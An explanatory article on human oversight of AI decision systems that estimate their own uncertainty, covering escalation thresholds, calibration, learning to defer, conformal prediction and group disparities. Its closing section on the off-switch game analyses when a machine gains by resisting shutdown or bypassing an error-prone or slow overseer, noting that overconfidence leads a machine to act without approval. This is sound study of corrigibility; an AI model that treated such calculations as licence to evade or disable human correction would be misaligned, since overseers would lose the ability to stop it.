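# Human Oversight of AI Decision Systems That Can Report Their Own Uncertainty

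## Machine self-assessment and human oversight: the basic terms

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) broadly, as the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who usually has the authority to change how the system runs or what follows from its output. Many supervised systems are automated decision systems, which make or recommend decisions about people or actions, such as a loan, a diagnosis, or a change to a program's code. Some also produce a self-assessment, which is an estimate of how likely their answer is to be right, and pass doubtful cases to a person.

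A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 loan applications a week. Its software predicts whether each applicant will repay and reports its confidence in the prediction. When its confidence is 90% or more, the software approves or refuses the loan by itself. When its confidence is lower, as it is for 80 of the applications, it sends the file to a loan officer. This hand-over is called escalation, and the 90% line is the escalation threshold. The officer no longer reads the other 920 files. If the software can identify the decisions it is likely to get wrong, why should anyone read the rest?

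The reason to read the 920 files that were not escalated is that they may contain unflagged errors, which are wrong decisions that the software makes with high confidence and so does not escalate. If there are eighteen such errors, even a careful officer who reads only the 80 escalated files will miss them all, but if there are none, reading the other 920 wastes the week.

Self-assessment in this sense implies nothing about consciousness. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on whether large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text) can monitor their own performance. It reports the view that these models merely reproduce patterns of self-reflection from their training data. Even if that view is right, a confidence figure can help the loan officer as long as it tends to be lower for wrong decisions than for right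 ones.

### Approval, veto and command

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve every decision before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. "Human in command" means that people decide whether, where and under what rules the system operates. One organisation can have all three at once, with different people in each role.

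*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes humans "in the loop" from humans "on the loop" by their causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process finishes by default but they can stop or change it. Someone whose signature is mandatory is therefore in the loop even if they never read the file.

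An older scale sorts the same arrangements into ten levels of automation. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* covers underwater vehicles that an operator controls from a distance with the help of a computer. Later authors condensed the original table to roughly the following; the right-hand column adds the terms used in this section.

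| Level | What the computer does | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
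| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | On the loop, if the person can still intervene |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The same |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The same, but the person may never hear of the case |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | None |

Baum and Laux place the important break between levels 5 and 6, where the human's role changes from approving decisions to vetoing them, though on the scale this is only one more step. If the loan officer goes home early, no loans go out at level 5 because each one needs approval, but all of them go out at level 6 because nobody is there to veto them.

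The lender's software works at different levels for different files. It works at level 4 or below for the 80 escalated files, since the officer decides those. For the remaining 920 it works at about level 9, because the software refers a case to a person only when its own confidence figure falls below the threshold. The self-assessment therefore also determines how much human control each applicant gets, and an error in it can leave a case that needed review without a reviewer.

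Human command includes choosing a rung on the ladder, so it is not itself one of the rungs. It comes close to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits before the system acts and revise them based on the results. Their example is a car's emergency brake. No driver can correct it in the half-second when it fires, but somebody can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The lender's managers do something similar when they set the threshold at 90% and reconsider it every quarter.

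Other papers define these terms differently. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) counts a person as in the loop if they influence "most or all" of the system's decisions. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a nurse who considers a model's verdict that a patient is ineligible for emergency care, judges it wrong and overrides it. It classes her as on the loop, but by the definitions above, she could be in or on the loop, depending on whether the verdict would have taken effect without her. Part of the confusion arises because "human in the loop" has been used differently in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the person supplies feedback for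 further training.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept the term "loop" for some machines but reject it for the decision systems now in use. A remote-controlled vehicle has a loop because information comes in from the sensors and instructions go back to the motors. A loan decision does not go back to the many sources of the applicant's data. Their stronger objection is that the term reassures the public while hiding what the person sees, when they can intervene, and whether doing so changes anything.

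That complaint is fair, and a definition based on causal position does not fully answer it. Baum and Laux concede this, and they call someone an overseer only if that person has the preparation and opportunity to monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. An employee who clicks "approve" a thousand times without judging anything is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself, can lead even a conscientious employee to do the same, and experiments have measured how often this happens.

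Independence of judgement also matters. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. Over months, the clinician's sense of which cases are dangerous has come to resemble the system's predictions. The clinician can still override the system, that is, depart from its output, but the clinician's second opinion now shares some of the system's blind spots.

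### What a system can report about its own errors

The phrase "it knows when it may be wrong" covers three different abilities. First, a system may indicate that it can err in general, as a chatbot does with a standing notice that its answers can contain mistakes. Because the notice is the same under every answer, it gives a reader no reason to check one answer before another. Second, a system may have an accurate estimate of how often it errs. Third, it may be able to indicate which of its current answers are wrong. Only the third ability makes selective review efficient, and a system can have an excellent error estimate without it.

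In an invented example of the gap, three versions of the lender's software each predict that the same ten applicants will repay. Eight repay and two default. The versions differ only in the confidence they assign to their predictions.

| | Flat version | Graded version | Inflated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in forecasts 1–6 (right) | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| Confidence in forecasts 7–8 (right) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
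| Confidence in forecasts 9–10 (wrong) | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% | 98.2% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Files escalated at a 90% threshold | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Errors among the escalated files | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The flat version, which gives all ten loans 80% confidence, meets this standard exactly because eight of them are good. But its scores can't help the officer choose which files to review, since the two bad loans have the same score as the good ones. If files below 90% confidence go to the officer, all ten do, and if the threshold is 75%, none do.

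Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which the flat version's confidence cannot do. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The graded version is as well calibrated as the flat one, but it gives lower confidence to four files, and the officer finds both defaults by reading those four. With the flat version, an officer who read four files at random would find 0.8 defaults on average.

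The inflated version ranks the forecasts perfectly, with both errors at the bottom, but it is overconfident by about 18 percentage points (average stated confidence minus actual success rate). At the lender's threshold, both bad loans go out unflagged. A manager who knew this could raise the threshold to 97% and catch them both. Poor calibration can therefore be corrected when someone has records of past outcomes, but no change of threshold will help the flat version.

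Liu and colleagues use the psychological term for discrimination, metacognitive sensitivity, and describe a measure that separates it from skill at the task. In signal detection theory, a mathematical account of telling signals from noise, d′ scores the answers and meta-d′ scores the confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings capture all the information in the evidence behind the answers. Below 1, some of that information is lost before the confidence rating is made. Above 1, the rating draws on information that was not used to choose the answer.

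All these scores describe a particular set of cases. If the lender tests its software in a boom and a recession follows, the new applicants will differ from those in the test. This change is called a distribution shift, and it can make both the forecasts and the confidence figures less reliable. The software may still report 95% confidence for a kind of borrower that was absent from its earlier data.

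### Where the confidence figure comes from

A system that sorts cases into classes usually computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The standard conversion, softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. With scores of 2 for "repay" and 0 for "default", the probability of repayment is e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. This figure requires no extra computation. But the probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed classes, so even an application full of typing errors is assigned probabilities of "repay" and "default", and one may be much higher than the other. A language model computes similar probabilities for each next piece of text, but they measure how likely a wording is, and a true statement can be worded in many ways. Later training can also distort these probabilities. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that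 reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, alters its internal uncertainty.

Users can also ask a language model how confident it is, even if they have no access to its internals. The model will write "90% confident" after its answer or hedge in words. But the percentage is generated text and is not guaranteed to match the model's internal probabilities. Liu and colleagues call a match between the two faithful calibration. A perfectly faithful model could still mislead by accurately expressing an internal certainty that the facts do not support.

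A third method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in each run, and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers are the same, the confidence is 80%. The user has to run the model ten times and, if the answers are free text, decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method detects inconsistent answers, but it gives 100% confidence to a mistake the model makes every time.

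Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts whether its answer is right. They need many past answers already marked right or wrong, and the probe may fail on questions unlike those. According to Liu and colleagues, a model can contain information that predicts its success or failure without that information affecting what it does. Engineers can therefore use a probe to trigger escalation where the model alone would have gone ahead, although the assessment then comes from the probe they added rather than from the model itself.

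### Three positions on what people should review

One position is that a person should review every decision. Its defenders argue that nobody can say in advance where unflagged errors lie, so only a reviewer who sees every decision has a chance of catching each one. The reviewer may also have information that the software lacks, such as a telephone call in which the applicant explained a missed payment. Baum and Laux note that European data protection law, which forbids certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", is commonly read as requiring a person to take part in each decision. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that practitioners almost universally agree that a human in the loop is the current default, though many expect to move people onto the loop as trust in the systems grows.

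Full review takes a lot of time, and its quality is open to doubt. At six minutes a file, the lender's 1,000 applications take 100 hours a week. Under that load, a reviewer's signature easily becomes a formality. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government and argues that oversight policies of this kind let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shirk responsibility for the harm. Defenders of full review can answer that this is a reason to give reviewers more time and authority. They can also answer that a poor check on the 920 files is better than none, though that is an empirical question.

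Another view is that a person should review the cases the system escalates. The 80 doubtful files take eight hours, and the officer can give each one real attention. Liu and colleagues describe a clinical system that answers "I don't know" and refers the case to a clinician when the evidence conflicts, key patient information is missing or the question is outside its scope. This approach depends entirely on discrimination, and it lets the system under review determine what the reviewer sees. It may also wear down the reviewer. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with the harder part of a job and less practice at it. An officer who sees only borderline files may forget what an ordinary one looks like.

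In the remaining position, people oversee the system as a whole rather than individual cases. They set the rules, review samples of finished decisions and correct the system when the samples reveal a fault. Suppose that 18 of the lender's 920 unreviewed decisions are wrong and an auditor draws 50 at random each week. Each week's sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one error. After ten weeks the auditor has probably seen around ten errors, which may be enough to notice that most of them concern the self-employed. Baum and Laux think that well-prepared supervision from outside the decision chain can protect people better than perfunctory approval inside it. For systems that act too fast or too often for anyone to follow, it may be the only kind available. But it can leave individual errors uncorrected. An applicant who was wrongly refused a loan in March gains nothing from a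 rule that the lender corrects in June, unless there is also a way to appeal.

A stricter version would keep people out of individual decisions even where they have the time. The argument is that if the software is right more often than the officer on any set of yes-or-no decisions, an officer who overrides it at every disagreement will spoil more right decisions than they correct wrong ones. Whether the software is right more often depends on which applications are in the set. It may well be over all 1,000 applications, while the officer may be right more often on the 80 where the software's own confidence is low.

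## When a system should pass a decision to a person: the mathematics

Two costs determine when the lender's 90% escalation threshold is right. A review costs c_l, which is mostly the reviewer's time, and a wrong decision costs a larger amount, c_w. Right decisions cost nothing. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) sets up the problem this way for language models that act on a person's behalf.

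Suppose the system's answer has a probability p of being right. If the system acts on it, the expected cost is (1 − p)c_w, the chance of an error times the price of one. If the system escalates to a reviewer who is always right, the cost is c_l. Escalation is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p)c_w, which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the system should act alone only when its confidence is above 75%. At 70% confidence, acting costs on average 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times as much as a review, so the system should pass the decision to a person. At 80%, the figure falls to 0.8, so the system should act.

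The formula can also be used to find how costly a wrong decision must be for a given threshold to make sense. For a threshold of 90%, it must cost as much as ten reviews, which take the loan officer one hour at six minutes a file. A defaulted loan surely costs more. If it costs as much as a hundred reviews, the threshold should be 99%, and the officer should also review every file on which the software's confidence is between 90% and 99%.

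The two kinds of mistake may differ in cost. Suppose lending to someone who defaults costs 20 times as much as a human review, and refusing a good borrower costs five times as much. The software should then approve a loan without review only when the probability of repayment is above 95%, refuse one without review only when it is below 20%, and escalate everything in between. The mathematics does not determine whose losses c_w should include. A lender that counts only its own will assign a low cost to wrongful refusals, so the people it wrongly refuses will seldom get a human reviewer.

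### Reviewers who make mistakes

In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model the right answer is, by definition, whatever the human prefers, so the reviewer cannot be wrong. A real loan officer can be. Let h be the probability that the reviewer decides the case correctly. Escalation now costs c_l for the review plus (1 − h)c_w for the errors that the reviewer makes, and it is cheaper than acting when

p < h − c_l/c_w.

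| Price of a wrong decision | h = 1 | h = 0.9 | h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 reviews | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| 10 reviews | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 100 reviews | 99% | 89% | 79% |

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when there is no penalty for a review, the system should hand over a case if its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. They add that a review penalty fits easily into the analysis. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also includes such a penalty, defining the loss from a referral as the expert's error multiplied by a weight, plus a fixed amount for the consultation.

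Less reliable reviewers should therefore receive fewer cases, even when the stakes are high. However serious errors become, the threshold never rises above h, because passing a case to someone more likely to get it wrong adds errors. In a yes-or-no decision, the system's confidence in its top answer is at least 50%. So if preventing one error is worth four reviews, a reviewer who is right 75% of the time or less should receive no cases.

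The relevant h is the reviewer's accuracy on the case at hand. Suppose a loan officer is right about 95% of ordinary files but only 70% of borderline ones, and an error costs as much as ten reviews. The threshold for a borderline file is then 60%, but a manager who had tested the officer only on ordinary files would set it at 85%. Because escalated files are mostly borderline, the reviewer's average accuracy over all files tends to overstate their accuracy on the escalated ones.

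### What overconfidence does to the threshold

The system has only an estimate of p, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out what happens when that estimate is too high or too low by a constant amount. If the system adds 10 points to every true probability, a case with a 66% chance of being right shows a confidence of 76% and clears a threshold of 75%. The system is in effect applying a threshold of 65%, so it acts on cases with true probabilities between 65% and 75% that it should have escalated. An underconfident system escalates cases that it should have decided itself.

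If an error is as bad as four reviews, wrongly acting and wrongly escalating are about equally bad. Acting on a case with a 70% chance of being right has an expected loss of 1.2 reviews, compared with 1 for escalating it, so acting wastes 0.2 reviews. Escalating a case at 80% wastes the same amount. If an error is as bad as a hundred reviews, the threshold for acting is 99%, and overconfidence can lose much more per case than underconfidence. A system that is overconfident by 10 points will act on a case with an 89% chance of being right, for an expected loss of 11 reviews instead of the 1 needed to escalate. A system that is underconfident by 10 points will escalate everything, which wastes at most one review per case.

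Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% cancels a constant bias of 10 points, but the bias may vary from case to case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested eight language models and found that the size and direction of the bias differed between models and between tasks.

### From Chow's rule to selective prediction

The perfect-reviewer formula is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in work on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in general form: a classifier should decline to answer when its highest class probability is at most 1 − c(x), where c(x) is the cost of declining case x. If the cost of an error is set to 1, c(x) equals c_l/c_w.

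A system can misjudge exact probabilities and still escalate the right cases, provided that each estimate falls on the correct side of the rule's thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with two classes and c = 0.2. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" when it is below 20%, and otherwise declines. If it estimates 96% when the true probability is 88%, it still answers "yes," as it should under the rule.

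Near the threshold, a small error in a probability estimate can change the decision. Chow assumed that the probabilities were fully known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they usually are not. It cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performed badly when the estimates were far off and proposed separate thresholds for separate classes. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), calls the rule inappropriate whenever confidence scores are inexact estimates from data. Taken literally, that rules it out for nearly every system in use. A more practical reading is that the formula gives a starting value, and that the organisation should then try several thresholds on past cases with known outcomes and keep the one with the lowest total loss.

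Organizations often cannot quantify the harm of an error, but they know how many cases their staff can review. In selective prediction, a manager sets either the share of cases the system may decide or the tolerable error rate among them, and this determines how confident the system must be to decide a case. Raising this confidence threshold usually lowers the error rate on the decided cases but leaves more cases undecided. A graph of accuracy against the share of cases decided shows the available choices. It cannot show how many errors the system and the reviewers make together, because the method does not model the reviewers.

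### A queue of 10,000 decisions

In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. It sends the 2,000 in which it is least confident to human reviewers, and these include 600 of the errors. The system's confidence is therefore useful for finding errors, since 2,000 cases picked at random would include only about 200. Accuracy is 95% on the 8,000 decisions the system makes alone, compared with 90% on all 10,000. But those 8,000 still include 400 errors, which even excellent reviewers can't correct because they never see them.

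The table gives the result for reviewers of different quality, assuming that their answer replaces the system's. Costs are in units of one review.

| Reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases | Errors that remain | Total cost if an error costs 4 | Total cost if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 100% | 400 | 3,600 | 42,000 |
| 90% | 600 | 4,400 | 62,000 |
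| 80% | 800 | 5,200 | 82,000 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 6,000 | 102,000 |

The system is right on 70% of the escalated cases, so reviewers who are also right on 70% do not reduce the number of errors. When errors are cheap, even reviewers who are right on 90% do not save enough to cover the cost of reading all 2,000 cases. The system should then escalate fewer cases, which agrees with the 65% threshold in the earlier table. When errors are expensive, reviewing the escalated cases saves much more than it costs, but even with perfect reviewers, errors in the cases that were not escalated still cost 40,000.

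If reviewers were perfect, having them read the other 8,000 files as well would be worthwhile if an error cost more than 20 reviews, because they would find one error in every 20 files. If an error cost as much as 100 reviews, full review would cut the total cost from the equivalent of 42,000 reviews to 10,000. Imperfect reviewers would need to be very accurate to help, because the system is already right on 95% of these files. If their verdicts replaced the system's and an error again cost as much as 100 reviews, they would have to be right more than 96% of the time to justify their cost. Below 95%, they would add more errors than they removed. The case for full review therefore depends on how accurate people are when nearly every decision they check is correct. Where they are not accurate enough, a random audit can still estimate how many unflagged errors there are.

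Raising the threshold slightly would catch those of the 400 in which the system's confidence is just above the current threshold, but not those in which it is 99% confident.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule and selective prediction use only the system's confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that the decision to pass on a case should also depend on who receives it. They imagine a program for detecting melanoma that does badly on non-pigmented tumours and so passes them to a doctor. If the doctor does even worse on such tumours, the program should decide these cases itself, even when its confidence is low. The doctor may also know some diseases so well that the program should pass them on even when it is fairly confident. In their method, called learning to defer, the system is penalized during training for its own errors on the cases it keeps and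 for the reviewer's errors on the cases it passes on.

When the penalty for passing a case to a person is the same for every case, the new training objective reduces to the older one for learning when to reject. A system that escalates based only on its own uncertainty therefore treats the reviewer as equally good at every case.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on health insurance data and on the COMPAS records, which concern reoffending by criminal defendants. They had no data on real reviewers, so they trained a second program to simulate one and gave it information that the system lacked. In one test they reversed 30% of the simulated reviewer's answers for younger defendants, or for men in the health data, which made it less accurate overall than the system. The system learned to keep more of the cases on which the reviewer was unreliable and pass on more of the others. The best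 combinations of system and reviewer were more accurate than either the reviewer or a standard classifier alone.

This result answers the argument that people should stay out of individual decisions once software is more accurate on average. A less accurate reviewer can still help if the system passes on the cases that reviewer judges well. However, the test favoured the reviewer. In the COMPAS data, the simulated reviewer was also told whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which is part of the outcome the system had to predict. Few real judges have information that good. The simulated reviewer's weakness was also fixed and easy to identify, whereas a person's may change with fatigue or experience.

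Mozannar and Sontag made the method simpler to train. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, so a single model learns both the task and when to pass a case to the expert, using past cases where the expert's decision is known. They also show why building the most accurate classifier first and adding the escalation rule later can be a mistake. If a simple model cannot learn every kind of case, it does better to concentrate on those the expert handles badly. Such a model could be a poor choice to run without the expert.

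In one of their experiments, the expert was a simulated average human, built from crudworkers' labels for photographs in ten categories, who was right 95.2% of the time. With the joint method, the system and expert together were right 96.3% of the time, and the system passed about 48% of the photographs to the expert. A simpler method, which estimates the two confidences separately and picks the higher, was right 95.1% of the time and passed on about 21%. The joint method therefore needed roughly 23 extra reviews for each extra error it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends again on the ratio of c_w to c_l.

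All of this requires records of how particular people decide particular cases, and those people change. Later work addresses some of the difficulties. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a changing set of experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method for controlling how the workload is shared.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

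Every rule so far depends on confidence figures that may be wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a set of answers instead of one. Even when the confidence figures are wrong, the set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Statisticians call this probability "coverage", a word that writers on selective prediction use for the share of cases the system decides.

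Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The lender would set aside, say, 500 past loans not used in training. For each loan, it computes a score equal to one minus the probability the software gave to the actual outcome, so a high score means a poor prediction. It sorts the scores and takes the 451st smallest. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new applicant includes every outcome to which the software gives a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with an 88% chance of repaying gets the set "repay". An applicant with a 60% chance gets "repay or default", and the lender could send that file to the officer.

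The guarantee holds because a new loan drawn from the same population is equally likely to take any place in the ranking among the 500 old ones. The chance that its score falls within the first 451 of 501 places is therefore just over 90%, however bad the software is. Bad software gives larger and less useful sets. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples, so the coverage a user gets from one sample may differ. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about 1,000 past cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

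The 90% guarantee applies to all files together, so the error rate can be higher than 10% among the files that no person reads. A set that contains both outcomes cannot be wrong, which means all the errors fall among the other files. If half the applicants get sets with both outcomes, the error rate among the rest can be as high as 20% while the guarantee still holds. A guarantee for the decisions that the software makes alone requires a separate calculation.

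The guarantee also does not apply to any single person. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Better engineering will not remove this problem. Earlier work had proved that, for continuous measurements, a method that guarantees coverage at essentially every individual set of characteristics, without assumptions about the data, must produce intervals of infinite expected length. The paper shows that even to guarantee 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, a method can do essentially no better than to give everybody intervals with 99.5% coverage, which are generally far too wide to be useful.

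Weaker guarantees are possible. An organisation can run the procedure separately for each group it names beforehand, if it has enough past cases from each. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends this to broader classes of groups and shifts that the user specifies. These guarantees do not cover groups that nobody thought to name.

The guarantee also fails after a distribution shift. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a program that reads brain or body scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then used where 95% of patients are adults. If its coverage is 99% for infants and 81% for adults, the average is 90% in the calibration data but about 82% in use. Developers who know how the mix has changed can correct for it by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new patients. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*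 (2019) proves that this weighting restores coverage when the ratio between the new and old frequencies is known, and notes that a large number of new cases, even without outcomes, may be enough to estimate the ratio well.

According to *KMM-CP* (2026), reweighting works only if the calibration data include the kinds of case that now arrive and the link between a case's characteristics and its outcome stays the same. A recession changes that link for the lender, because applicants with the same income and credit history default more often than before, and reweighting loans from the boom cannot show how much more often.

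### Unequal errors between groups

Selective prediction can raise average accuracy while helping some groups much less than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models on five collections of photographs, chest X-rays and texts. They gradually raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the decisions the models still made, both overall and for each group. Average accuracy rose in all five, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy usually gained little, and in one collection its accuracy fell.

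On MultiNLI, where a model judges how the meaning of one sentence relates to that of another, withholding the least confident half of the decisions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in portraits, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose.

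This happens because models learn shortcuts. Patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then tend to miss untreated patients, who most need a correct reading, and it may miss them with high confidence. When it does, a confidence threshold will not send them to a radiologist. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetrical confidence distributions, a higher threshold lowers accuracy in any group where the model starts out right less than half the time. This is because removing the doubtful cases leaves mostly confident mistakes.

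The study used datasets in which earlier research had already found such shortcuts, so its results do not show how common the problem is. Still, an organisation can see its average accuracy improve and miss the harm entirely. Training the model to minimise error in the worst-off group helped a good deal. Every group then gained from a higher threshold, though small gaps remained on two of the datasets. This training needs group labels, which are not always available.

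Jones and colleagues measured only the decisions that the models kept. Good reviewers might narrow the gaps on the cases passed to them, but Mozannar and Sontag found that even a fair reviewer may not help. They compared how often software that flags hate speech and offensive language wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The false-positive rates differed by about 23 percentage points for the software alone, and by 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the system passed cases to that reviewer by comparing confidences, the combined difference was 45 points. With a reviewer who made more mistakes on the other tweets, it fell to 15. To find out whether escalation treats groups equally, an organisation has to measure the final decisions of the software and its reviewers together.

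## Whether an uncertain system has reason to accept correction: the off-switch game

An escalation threshold protects people only if the system follows it. The lender's software cannot bypass it, because a fixed rule sends every file below 90% confidence to the loan officer. A more autonomous system, such as one that runs programs on a person's computer, may be able to act without approval or disable the means of stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small mathematical model to examine when such a system would have an incentive to do either.

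An older argument holds that a machine built to pursue almost any goal will resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". "The Off-Switch Game", which he co-wrote, argues that a machine may do better by letting a person stop it if it is unsure what that person wants.

### Why waiting is never worse with a perfect overseer

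In the game, a machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, which may be positive or negative. The machine has only a probability for each possible value, and its goal is to get the best result for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

| Machine's move | Result if the person would allow the action | Result if the person would stop it |
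|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits | U | 0 |

A rational person, in this model, allows the action when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than U, the result of acting, and never less than 0, the result of switching off. The same holds on average over everything the machine thinks possible:

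E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the highest expected value the machine can get without the person. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

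Waiting helps because the person's decision depends on U. If the person tossed a coin, the action would go ahead half the time whether it was good or bad, and waiting would be worth only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which gives the machine no information about its plan.

The machine can be unsure about facts as well as about what people want. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine that knows exactly what the person wants may still lack a key fact, and so choose something the person knows to be disastrous.

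### Overseers who make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

The value of waiting is at least 4, the value of acting, only if e is at most 1/3. The more confident the machine is that the action is good, the more reliable the person has to be for waiting to be at least as good as acting.

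| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2e | 4% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

Overconfidence has the same effect as real knowledge. If the true probability is 0.8 but the machine puts it at 0.98, it will bypass a person who errs 10% of the time, even though waiting for that person is worth 6.8 and acting is worth 4. Programming the machine to be more doubtful than its evidence warrants does not solve this, because it then asks too often or gives up good actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

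For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from waiting as

σ²r − |μ|c.

Here r is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises as U rises, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting only to the extent that the person is more likely to allow the action when U is higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

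*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the convenient assumptions of the bell curve and the particular pattern of human error. It shows that five numbers determine the machine's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

In this model, the machine can gain by bypassing a person whose time is free only if that person wrongly stops some good actions. If the person wrongly stops a share b of good actions and wrongly allows a share m of bad ones, waiting in the first example is worth 8(1 − b) − 4m. A person who approves everything has b = 0 and m = 1, so waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. The machine has no reason to evade this person, but their oversight protects nobody. If a person stops every harmful action but also 60% of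 the good ones, waiting is worth 3.2, less than the 4 from acting.

When the person's time has a price, the machine must also weigh the cost of asking, as with the escalation threshold.

### What the person knows and the machine does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their version, each side sees part of the situation, and both still want the same result. They prove that if the person sees everything the machine sees, the machine can always defer without loss. If the machine sees everything the person sees, it need never defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

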